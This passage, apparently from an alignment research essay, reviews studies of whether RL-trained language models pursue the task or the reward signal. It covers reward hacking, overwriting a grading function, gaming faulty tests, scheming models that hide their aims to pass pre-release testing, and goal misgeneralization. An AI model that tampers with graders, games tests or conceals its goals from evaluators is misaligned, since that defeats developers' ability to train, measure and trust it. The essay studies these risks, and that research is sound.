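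The four models then went through the same *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They were trained to imitate example conversations, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on extra stories of misbehavior also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. They also found that good examples in pretraining did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned when they later trained it on a narrow set of unsafe data.

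This is decent evidence that writing about AI can shape how a model acts when it plays an AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether models learn to pursue reward, because the scenarios concern power, deception and flattery, and a small model's multiple-choice answers reveal very little about what it would pursue.

### Documents about reward itself

Anthropic had already run a more relevant experiment in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training pretrained models on invented documents about Claude, Anthropic's own model. In one set of about 150 million tokens, Claude aims above all to maximize its reward function and cheats whenever it can. In the other, of about 92 million tokens, Claude aims above all to fulfill the user's intent and never cheats. Both sets discuss reward and reinforcement learning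 at length, and neither contains a worked example of cheating. The two sets therefore come close to promoting the proximal and distal hypotheses, respectively.

The models then handled requests that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. They could reason beforehand in a scratchpad that, according to the prompt, nobody would oversee. A second model judged whether each response gamed the request and whether the scratchpad reasoned about maximizing reward. These are the rates for the two most capable models, one the largest in an internal series and the other a base version of Claude Haiku:

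| Documents added | Largest model: gaming | Largest model: reward reasoning | Haiku: gaming | Haiku: reward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude maximizes reward | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Claude serves the user | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The documents changed how much the models reasoned about reward far more than they changed behavior. In the largest model, gaming roughly doubled while talk of reward rose about fifteenfold. In the bottom row, documents about a Claude that serves the user made the largest model game less but reason about reward more. Hu and colleagues attribute this to one of the invented facts, that following the user's intent is the most efficient way to maximize reward. A model that believed this could pursue the reward signal and still behave impeccably, as long as it kept believing it.

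Results were less consistent in smaller models, and one mid-sized model did not game more after training on documents about a reward-maximizing Claude. The judgments were also imprecise, since the criteria included things like pretentious language. In a more precise test, the models wrote short Python programs and could see that their code could overwrite the function that graded it, a form of reward tampering. After light training on answer format, the model given documents about a reward-maximizing Claude tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model given no added documents. Only the former ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

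Very little of this survived realistic post-training. Overwriting fell to zero, or to within error of zero, whether Hu and colleagues used supervised conversations or reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Gaming stayed slightly higher, though some of those differences may be noise. The increase in reasoning about reward was less than one percentage point after supervised training and after the reinforcement learning that kept the scratchpad hidden.

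One additional experiment suggests that the documents still had an effect. Hu and colleagues first used supervised training to bring the models' reasoning about reward down to very low levels. They then ran reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and technically correct cheats. All the models learned to game the grader more, but those previously trained on documents about a reward-maximizing Claude reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. Apparently, the weight a model initially gives to a hypothesis can go unnoticed until later training rewards behavior that fits it. This is a toy result, and Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary, but it is the result I would most like to see repeated on a large scale, because developers normally judge a model by its behavior before the next round of training.

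### How much survives in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated the core of the Tice experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained a pretrained model on 230,000 of the synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, in a stage between pretraining and post-training called *midtraining*. One copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI, another trained on documents about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped the stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and question answering through supervised training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Tice and colleagues had not used. None received safety training.

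On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three chose the aligned answer far more often. The order did not hold on more realistic chat tests. There, the model trained on text about misbehavior usually did as well as the one trained on text about good behavior, and on one benchmark it did better. Both matched or beat the model trained on neither. On tasks where the models acted as agents, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

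OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment make the subject more salient whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, so the model learns good behavior faster later on. If so, a corpus full of warnings about reward-seeking AI would not necessarily make a model more likely to seek reward, and might make it less likely. The experiment used only one kind of document, so other kinds may have longer-lasting effects.

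Other work finds that the documents a model is trained on can matter a great deal when later training leaves a question open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values.

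*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly the same logical structure as the magic box. In an invented world, a model assigns trading runs to crews. It can follow a charter, which ranks crews on rules such as who has gone longest without work, or it can choose the cheapest crew. Copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow one principle or the other. All of them then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest, so the examples could not favor either motive. When the researchers tested the copies on assignments where the two principles picked different crews, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This result fits the odds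 formula, in which the prior decides the outcome when the data are neutral.

Then they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first copy, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. Baines and colleagues find it surprising that so few examples could undo so much reading. I find it less surprising, because ambiguous examples don't change the odds between the two motives, however many there are, while conflicting ones do. If each of the 164 favored the new motive by only two to one, together they would multiply the odds by 2<sup>164</sup>. Gradient descent is not Bayes' rule, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a bias toward the task protects a model only while its training contains no cases in which the task and the signal diverge. Cohen's agent had to create such a case with a sheet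 of paper. A flawed grader creates them without any action by the model, although the model still has to stumble on the exploit.

Ambiguous rewards also had a different effect from ambiguous demonstrations when Baines and colleagues tested a smaller Gemma model. Training on text about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned from demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With reinforcement learning, the model came to prefer the cheapest crew whether or not it had been trained on that text, even though either motive earned the reward. Perhaps comparing prices without written reasoning is easier than applying a charter with several tie-breaks. If so, the result depends on how easily a network can compute an answer, which may have little to do with how often the motive appears in its training text.

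In another version of the study, the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, so the model could learn the other two only from documents about the charter. GLM followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had not been trained on those documents. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers applying the two clauses with documents that only described them. If models generally learn more from demonstrations than from descriptions, the countless pages of people doing things should outweigh a smaller number of essays about AIs that crave reward, which would favor the distal side. But human writing also demonstrates plenty of cheating, and the documents that Hu and colleagues used had an effect without containing any demonstrations.

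### Predicting a motive and having one

Before reading any extra documents, the two models in the Anthropic study reasoned about maximizing reward in 0.5% and 0.1% of responses. If these rates were treated as the probability in the inequality, with *G* = 10,000 and *c* = 1, the expected gains would be 50 and 10, and both models ought to start experimenting.

But the 0.5% is the share of responses that discuss reward after a prompt whose examples didn't, not a degree of belief. An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.005 takes that possibility into account in every decision, and will run the test every time if the stakes are high enough, whereas a language model that writes about reward in one response out of 200 simply does the task in the other 199.

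A pretrained model assigns probabilities to the ways a document might continue. Halfway through a novel about an embezzler, more embezzling is a good prediction, but making that prediction does not make the model pursue money. Tice and colleagues account for this by defining an *alignment prior* as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when conditioned to act as a particular persona. On this definition, a model has a separate prior for each role. The prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowered the rate of misaligned choices without changing the weights, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed *p*.

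Certainty about the source of reward settles what Cohen's agent does, but a language model may know that a test script computes its training reward and still write code for the sake of the person who asked. What a model says it prefers is also a poor guide to what it does. After the 164 conflicting examples, the GLM copy that had read about the charter knew it as well as before and still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit, but it mostly picked the cheapest crew. Some of the Gemma models that reasoned in writing quoted the charter word for word and then chose on price, and Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the models had lost track of the rules or were ignoring them.

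To separate the influence of pretraining text from the influence of reward, researchers could train a model on text that doesn't mention AI or reinforcement learning, put it through ordinary reinforcement learning, and see whether it came to pursue the reward over the task. Turner includes a version of this experiment among the conditions for settling his predictions. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues built is close to what the experiment requires, but its post-training used only conversations and preference pairs. Their filter also looked for writing about machines, so it would have left the exam guides in.

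## Which motivation does reinforcement learning strengthen?

Pretraining leaves a model with some tendency to pursue the task itself and some tendency to seek the grader's approval. Reinforcement learning samples answers, scores them and strengthens the computations that produced the above-average ones, so it strengthens a motivation only through the answers that motivation leads to. Approval-seeking becomes more common if it leads to higher scores than pursuing the task does, and if the model tries it often enough for the difference to affect training.

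### Two motivations and a flawed grader

A small model makes this precise. Suppose that a language model acts on one of two motivations in each episode. With probability *s* it is signal-directed, and otherwise it is outcome-directed. In most episodes the grader agrees with the designers' intention, and both motivations earn the same reward. In a fraction *e* of episodes the two disagree, and siding with the grader earns an extra reward *d*. If a purely outcome-directed model earns *J*₀ on average, the mixed model earns

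*J* = *J*₀ + *s* · *e* · *d*

To keep *s* between 0 and 1, write it as *s* = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* is a number that training can move freely. The gradient on *z* is then

d*J*/d*z* = *s*(1 − *s*) · *e* · *d*

Training can reinforce signal-directed answers only when the model produces some, so *s* grows slowly when it is near zero. It also grows slowly near one, because few outcome-directed answers remain to be replaced.

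Take a grader that is wrong in 5% of episodes (*e* = 0.05), with *d* = 1. At *s* = 0.01 the gradient is about 0.0005. At *s* = 0.5 it is 0.0125, which is 25 times as large. If each update moves *z* by exactly the gradient, the time that signal-directed behavior takes to reach half of all episodes depends heavily on where it starts:

| Starting share | Gradient at the start | Updates needed to reach 50% |
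|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0045 | about 270 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | about 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.00005 | about 20,000 |

A starting share ten times smaller requires roughly ten times as much training. By contrast, if each conflicting episode favored the signal by two to one, a Bayesian learner would need about seven such episodes to go from 1% to 50%, and about ten to get there from 0.1%. A low prior therefore slows this kind of training much more than the odds formula for Cohen's agent suggests.

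The source of the conflicting examples also matters. When a model learns by imitating a signal-directed demonstration, the push on *z* is 1 − *s*, which is close to its maximum when the motivation is rare. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the example itself, which multiplies the average push by *s* and makes it a hundred times weaker at *s* = 0.01. This may partly explain why 164 demonstrations were enough to overturn a motive in the trading-crew experiment by Baines and colleagues. A grader that was wrong equally often would have had far less effect at first.

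These figures are averages, and real training works with samples. At *s* = 0.01, a signal-directed answer coincides with a faulty grade about once in 2,000 episodes. If the starting share were one in a million, that would happen once in 20 million episodes, and a run that ended sooner would probably never strengthen the motivation at all. (Some common algorithms divide rewards by their spread within a group of answers, which gives a rare success a bigger push and shortens these delays.)

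### When both motivations earn full marks

If the grader is never wrong, *e* = 0 and average reward doesn't depend on *s*. The gradient is then zero, so the outcome depends on the prior. But this assumes that the model always acts on one of the two motivations and always succeeds, whereas real models sometimes fail.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety group Geodesic, models the effect of failure using a policy that chooses among three options. Two earn the same high reward, and the third earns less. Each option has a score that determines its probability, and each update to that score equals the option's probability times its *advantage*, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. The two good options have the same advantage, so the more probable one gets the larger update and its lead grows.

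Suppose a model is outcome-directed in 30% of episodes, signal-directed in 10%, and fails in the remaining 60%. Success earns 1 and failure 0. The average reward is 0.4, so both successful motivations have an advantage of 0.6. Multiplying this advantage by each motivation's frequency gives updates of 0.18 and 0.06. If training continues under this rule until failures fall to 1%, the model is outcome-directed in about 95% of episodes and signal-directed in about 4%. The ratio rises from 3:1 to about 24:1, even though both motivations earn the same reward.

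So an accurate grader can amplify the prior as well as preserve it. Whether this is good or bad depends on whether pretraining favors the task or the grader. Geodesic also simulated training with the two good options equally likely at the start. Which one took over depended on chance in the first few samples, and results varied most with small batches and large updates. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore end with the same score but different motivations.

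In another of the group's examples, the honest approach solves 80% of tasks and a hack always earns the reward (*e* = 0.2 and *d* = 1 in the terms used above). A policy that began with equal chances of honest work and hacking moved to the hack. One that began with hacking suppressed learned honest work first, but it too moved to the hack after enough further updates, because training in this model eventually leads to the highest reward. With random sampling, even starting points that looked safe on average sometimes led to an early hack, which training then reinforced until it persisted. A good prior therefore delays hacking under a flawed grader, and the delay is longer when the policy tries the hack less often.

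Geodesic stresses that these toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. The toy models represent each motivation as a single option with its own probability, whereas in a network the computations that serve two motivations overlap heavily. If a model reads the task, writes the code and checks it the same way under both motivations, an update after a success mostly strengthens the computations they share. The two-motivation model also leaves out any penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and it holds *e* fixed, whereas in practice developers repair graders when they notice an exploit and add harder tasks on which honest work fails more often.

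### Skill and variety

Another simplification is the assumption that both motivations perform equally well whenever the grader is right. Thinking about the grader might help a model work out what a vague task requires, or it might waste effort. *Physics of RL* (2026), a theoretical essay by a researcher who had seen reward-seeking reasoning emerge in a real training run, examines this difference in performance.

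The essay divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. If *p* is the share that do, the expected reward in one training environment is

*p* × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − *p*) × (local skill)

Each skill is the average reward for attempts of that kind. Local skill consists of habits that work in one environment but may not transfer to others. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

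In a single environment, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if it initially gets more reward and local skill catches up slowly. It can also become dominant without an initial lead if the model improves at it much faster. But if local skill catches up quickly, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it can spread. Reward-seeking can become dominant even with a perfectly accurate grader, because training strengthens whichever way of thinking produces better work.

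If reasoning about reward transfers between environments and local habits do not, each new environment further strengthens reward-seeking, while local habits have to be learned from scratch. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. The smaller the starting share of reward-seeking, the more environments this takes, and the relation is close to a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales.

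This is a real reason to worry about the training of leading models, which covers many kinds of task. But the comparison is between reward-seeking and narrow habits, and for a pretrained model, "do what the prompt asks" is as general a rule as "please the grader". One commenter on the essay similarly noted that arithmetic generalizes widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety in training tasks should therefore favor both aims over specialized habits. Which aim it favors more would still depend on how often the graders are wrong and on which way of thinking works better when they are right. The essay also assumes that practice at one kind of reasoning never improves the other, and its author says nobody should take the details too seriously until experiments on language models have tested them.

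### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a more general account. It analyzes AIs in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern survives to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to keep it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. The term describes how the AI behaves and doesn't imply that any part of the network looks like a desire.

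Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph for a coding agent in which the agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score a reward model gives, which together make up the reward. A higher reward gives the patterns behind those actions more influence in deployment, and that influence affects the wider world, for example by giving the AI power in the long run. To estimate how strongly training favors a motivation, one finds its target on the graph and asks whether a pattern that pursues that target also gains influence in deployment.

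An agent might pursue something other than the reward itself, such as a high number in the log files that record its rewards. If it edits the logs but the training process uses a separate copy, the edit does not increase the reward used in training. If it cannot access the logs, its best plan is to pass the tests, and training strengthens its motivation just as it would strengthen a desire to pass the tests.

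Three families of motivation can reach the maximum score in this graph. A date function with twenty tests, one of which wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, shows how:

- **Seekers of reward or selection** aim at the reward or at something close to it, such as keeping their influence after training. They work out that the faulty test counts and write a special case for 1900. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several varieties.
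- **Schemers** want something that lies beyond training, such as power in ten years' time. They write the special case because a high score helps them reach the position from which they can pursue it.
- **Patchworks of narrower drives** combine many local aims. One might be to make failing tests pass and another to sound agreeable to the reward model. Such an agent writes the special case because a test is failing, and it may have no view about reward at all.

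All three pass twenty tests, while an agent with the intended motivation writes a correct function and passes nineteen. Whenever the reward departs from what the developers want, some other motivation can outscore the one they intended. Mallen and Shlegeris add that this does not rule out the intended motivation. Training rarely maximizes reward, and many models probably finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have raised it. An agent could also be outcome-directed in nearly everything and have a few bad habits that let it pass the remaining tests.

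The patchwork complicates the choice between the distal and proximal hypotheses because it games the grader without aiming at reward. Evidence that training produces cheating therefore does not by itself show that it produces models that pursue the reward signal. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen argues that the difference affects behavior after training. A capable agent that seeks reward would look for new ways to get it whenever circumstances allowed, while a patchwork that fits its training tasks is unlikely to pursue strategies unlike those it has practiced.

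Testing before release adds another round of selection. Developers can, for example, credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A strict reward-seeker accepts, and the developers can then retrain it or decline to release it, so it no longer has the best chance of surviving selection. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because it would lose the influence it wants by accepting. Such testing therefore helps filter out strict reward-seekers but may keep the models that are best at hiding what they want.

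### What decides between motivations that score equally

Selection leaves several candidate motivations, so the model needs a second factor, which Mallen and Shlegeris call "implicit priors". The term covers everything other than selection that makes one motivation more likely than another. It is broader than the prior from pretraining, since some of the forces they list come from the training process or the network itself.

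*Simplicity* may favor a single aim that covers every situation, because a network can represent it with fewer parameters than a long list of special drives. This would favor both reward-seeking and scheming. But like the argument from variety, this argument mainly counts against patchworks of drives, and "do what the prompt asks" is also a simple aim.

Schemers are at a disadvantage in *speed*. An agent that wants power in ten years has to work out that a high score serves that goal before it starts on the task, while an agent that simply wants the score can skip this step. Narrow drives are faster still. One reader objected that slowness can count against a pattern only by lowering its reward, which would make speed a form of selection. Mallen agreed about explicit penalties for long answers but pointed out that a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning fit into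 a single pass, whatever the reward.

*Imitation* draws the model toward the behavior in its pretraining text, and *salience* favors the intended goal if developers have described it to the model clearly and often. These forces are the most likely to favor the outcome, but they may also be the least durable. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of imitation to shrink as developers apply more reinforcement learning, while some other forces persist, including the tendency for a means to become an end. If a schemer does nothing but earn reward during training, the circuitry for its original goal goes unused and may gradually disappear, leaving a plain reward-seeker. An outcome-directed model whose tasks always came with a test suite might stop pursuing the outcome in the same way, though nobody seems to have shown this.

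Some people expect scheming because many different long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme. Another reader objected that the number of such goals is little evidence unless we know which goals neural networks tend to learn. Most of this list has the same problem. It gives the direction of each force but not its size, so we can't use it to estimate the probability that a given model is signal-directed.

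Mallen has since named a larger omission. The framework does not account for an AI reflecting on its own motives and revising them, which he thinks might turn out to be the dominant influence. It also leaves out the spread of ideas among AIs that share memories or messages. These gaps matter less for a language model fresh from training. In that case, the framework's main lesson holds up well, which is that reward narrows the set of possible motivations and other factors determine which of the remaining ones the model ends up with.

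### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on that last step predates modern chat assistants. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

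The reward was correct throughout, so *e* = 0, and "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward. The agent learned the one that was easier for its network. Different parts of the agent learned different substitutes. The component that estimates future reward gave its highest values next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the component that chooses actions kept going through it in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it.

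Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels brought the agent's goal much closer to the intended one of reaching the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to train agents that went to the coin wherever it was.

The necessary fraction varies by task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where two goals usually coincided, such as reaching the cheese and reaching the top left corner. They varied, from 0.001% to 10%, the share of mazes in which the goals differed. With ordinary training, the mouse needed a share of about 10% in two kinds of maze to reliably learn the right goal, and about 1% in the third. They also proved a theorem explaining why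 a threshold can exist. If total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1 and training stops once average reward is within *ε* of the best possible, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal can meet that standard whenever the goals differ in no more than *ε* of the mazes.

In those experiments the rare cases reward the right goal, but when a language model has a flawed grader, they reward the wrong one. An outcome-directed model then falls short of the maximum by *e* · *d*, so if training stops within that distance of the maximum, the model can remain outcome-directed, as its designers want. The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested could backfire here, though. Their method trains more often on the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. This taught the mouse the right goal at shares where ordinary training failed, but it depends on the reward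 being right in the rare cases. Where the grader is wrong, the same method would repeatedly train the model on tasks where a hack scores higher than honest work.

The coin agent is a poor guide to which motive a language model will learn when several would score equally well. It began with random weights, saw only pixels and had never encountered the idea of a coin or a reward process, so its only prior came from what was easy for its network to learn. A language model can read an instruction to collect the coin and knows what such instructions usually mean. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* says that pretraining teaches a model to simulate characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly selects among motives that a human-like character could have. Anthropic is less sure that this will last, because longer and more intensive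 post-training may make models less like characters. If so, the motives of the most heavily trained language models would depend somewhat more on what is easy to learn, as the coin agent's did, and less on what people write about.

### Predicting goals from a training history

Language models go through several stages of training with different rewards, whereas the coin agent went through one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how goals from successive stages combine, again using small agents in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents were then trained to reach a different object, and some training mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward. Brown and Young tested all 298 resulting agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276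 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

Training had not determined these choices, but they were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which one the agent preferred in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color. After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second goal lacked those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned much less about the new feature.

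To predict such preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young introduced *latent policy gradients*. The method replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers that stand for how much it values each color and shape. It then simulates training on those ten numbers, one stage after another. If *v* is the total value of the goal object and *σ*(*v*) is the resulting probability of going to it, the size of each update is proportional to

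(1 − *τv*) · *σ*(*v*)(1 − *σ*(*v*))

The second part is the same *s*(1 − *s*) factor as in the two-motivation model. The first part, in which *τ* is a constant, stops the updates once the goal is valuable enough. This explains why the agent learns new features only weakly. If it already values red, it values a red cross highly from the start, so training does little to make it value crosses.

The method has 57 settings, which Brown and Young fitted once for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when they compared only the two objects and ignored how often agents reached neither. Both figures are for agents used in the fitting, but the method's average error hardly rose on training histories left out of it. Settings fitted only to one-stage agents also gave useful predictions for two-stage agents. A version that used only the last stage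 did clearly worse, at 77.28%, so earlier training still affected the agents' preferences. The order of the stages mattered much less, since a version that treated them as simultaneous scored 87.10%, nearly as well as the full method.

Brown and Young did not test language models, and they list the limits of their setting as one kind of image-processing network, one algorithm, one type of task and at most two stages. The mazes also contained no grader whose approval an agent could have learned to seek, which limits what the results can show about whether models pursue the task or the reward signal. The idea that existing values take up the available reward could still apply to language models. If a pretrained model already works for the sake of the task and earns nearly full reward, training would do little to build a new motive. The reward it still misses would then matter most, and with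 a flawed grader, some of that reward can be earned only by cheating.

Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in language models that Geodesic cites. They used supervised training on mixed transcripts to build models that combined several ways of acting, and found that reinforcement learning could shift the mixture much as the toy models predict. Those mixtures were artificial. Geodesic proposes a more natural experiment. Researchers would give models a harmless habit that the grader ignores, such as calling bugs "goblins" in their reasoning. By varying how common the habit is at the start, they could measure whether reinforcement learning preserves it, erases it or makes it more common.

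## Does keeping a model close to its pretrained version prevent signal-seeking?

The toy models of selection did not include a *KL penalty*, which developers have often used in reinforcement learning. It penalizes a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed *reference model*. If signal-seeking is rare after pretraining, a large enough penalty might keep it rare. Cohen and three co-authors have argued that a very capable agent could get around a limit on how far it can move from the reference model, unless that limit is tight.

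### The price of an unlikely answer

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy *π* and a reference model *π*<sub>ref</sub>, it is the average of log[*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)] over the answers that *π* gives. An answer that *π* gives often and the reference model almost never gives adds a lot to it. Training with the penalty maximizes

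average reward − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>)

where *β* sets the price of moving away. The reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), so it has already moved a little from the pretrained model.

One policy maximizes this quantity, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves:

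*π*\*(*y* | *x*) = *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *Z*(*x*) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's, which gives a form that *GARDO* (2025) uses to explain reward hacking in image generators:

*π*\*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *π*\*(*y*₂ | *x*) = [*π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*₁ | *x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*₂ | *x*)] · exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*β*)

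This looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference model supplying the prior odds and the difference in reward taking the place of evidence.

Suppose that the reference model cheats on a task once in a million answers, and that cheating earns 1 while everything else earns 0. The best policy then depends on *β* as follows:

| *β* | Factor exp(1/*β*) | Odds of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0000027 to 1 |
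| 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.022 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 485 to 1 |

A policy that always cheats has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Its penalty is 13.8*β* and its gain in reward is 1, so the two balance at a *β* of about 0.072. Lowering *β* modestly, from above that value to below it, takes the best policy from almost never cheating to almost always cheating.

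Training may take a very long time to get there. In the previous section's two-motivation model, cheating would take about a million updates to reach half of all answers at *β* = 0.05 if the grader favored the cheat in every episode. At that setting, the penalty adds little to the protection that comes from the cheat being rare.

The penalty is more useful when the two motives earn the same reward. The exponential is then 1, so the best policy keeps them in their original ratio, whereas unpenalized training could turn a ratio of 3:1 into 24:1. Dymetman shows that under pass/fail rewards, as *β* shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with every failing answer removed and the rest kept in proportion. On a hard task where the reference model solves the problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and fools the tests once in 1,000, this filtered version still cheats ten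 times out of eleven. Dymetman also argues that a real network, which cannot represent the filtered model exactly, tends to collapse onto a few passing answers as *β* falls, and those answers need not be honest.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out what the penalty guarantees when a verifier accepts some wrong answers. If training starts at the reference model and follows the gradient exactly, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − *p*)/*β*, where *p* is the initial pass rate, and the probability of a hack cannot change by more than √(KL/2). For a model that initially passes 40% of the time, *β* = 0.2 allows a divergence of up to 3 nats, which puts the limit on that change at 1.22. Since a probability can never change by more than 1, the limit is informative for this model only when *β* is above 0.3.

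The penalty also limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but not in which direction. It depends on those two models, and neither shows whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the verifier's record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because swapping which accepted answers are correct would leave the record unchanged. The agent in front of the magic box had the same problem. Moya and colleagues propose checking some accepted answers for correctness and using the results in training.

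### What an imitator cannot rule out

A more basic problem arises when the reference model only imitates the people developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose that a person never forges signatures, but an imitator trained on the person's behavior has a one-in-a-thousand chance of forging one. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. This can happen because training makes the person's behavior likely under the imitator, but doesn't ensure that the person would be likely to do everything the imitator might do.

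Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator, which applies the simplicity prior described earlier to every program that could have produced the demonstrations. Suppose that an event *E* occurs for the first time in the agent's history. For any target value *v* below the best expected utility available, some policy exceeds *v* while diverging from the imitator, over the whole remaining lifetime, by fewer than

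*d* + *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*vξ*) bits

(The published version divides this sum by log 2, which at most loosens the bound.) *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something. The terms are:

- ***K*(*U*)** is the complexity of the utility function. For an agent that adds up its rewards, this is tiny.
- ***K*(*E*)** is the complexity of the new event, so the bound is tightest when the event is easy to describe.
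- ***K*(*vξ*)** is the complexity of the target value multiplied by *ξ*, the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the history so far. The search for a good policy needs this number as an input. One can choose *v* to make the product simple, perhaps at some cost in utility.
- ***d*** is a small constant for the code that holds the program together, such as a search tree and Bayes' rule.

The proof pairs every candidate description of the demonstrator with a second one that behaves identically until *E* happens and then pursues the utility function. The second description needs only a few more lines of code, so its prior weight is at most a fixed factor lower. Since *E* has never happened, the two have predicted past demonstrations equally well. Once *E* occurs, the imitator must therefore assign some probability to near-optimal pursuit of reward, even if the demonstrators would never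 behave that way.

That probability can be tiny and still be enough. If the sum came to 100 bits, the imitator might give the reward-maximizing behavior a probability of only 2<sup>−100</sup>. A policy that fully adopted the behavior would then diverge from the imitator by a total of about 69 nats over the rest of its life. At *β* = 0.2, the penalty would be about 14 units of reward, which an agent that gained one extra unit a day would make up in two weeks.

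More demonstrations barely help because the amount of data does not appear in the bound. More data matter only because they leave fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and such events effectively never run out. "It is now time step *T*" is always unprecedented, and however late the date, some later *T* has a short description, such as a one followed by a million zeros. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also imitate the reference model until a suitable event arrives, which uses none of its allowance for diverging from that model.

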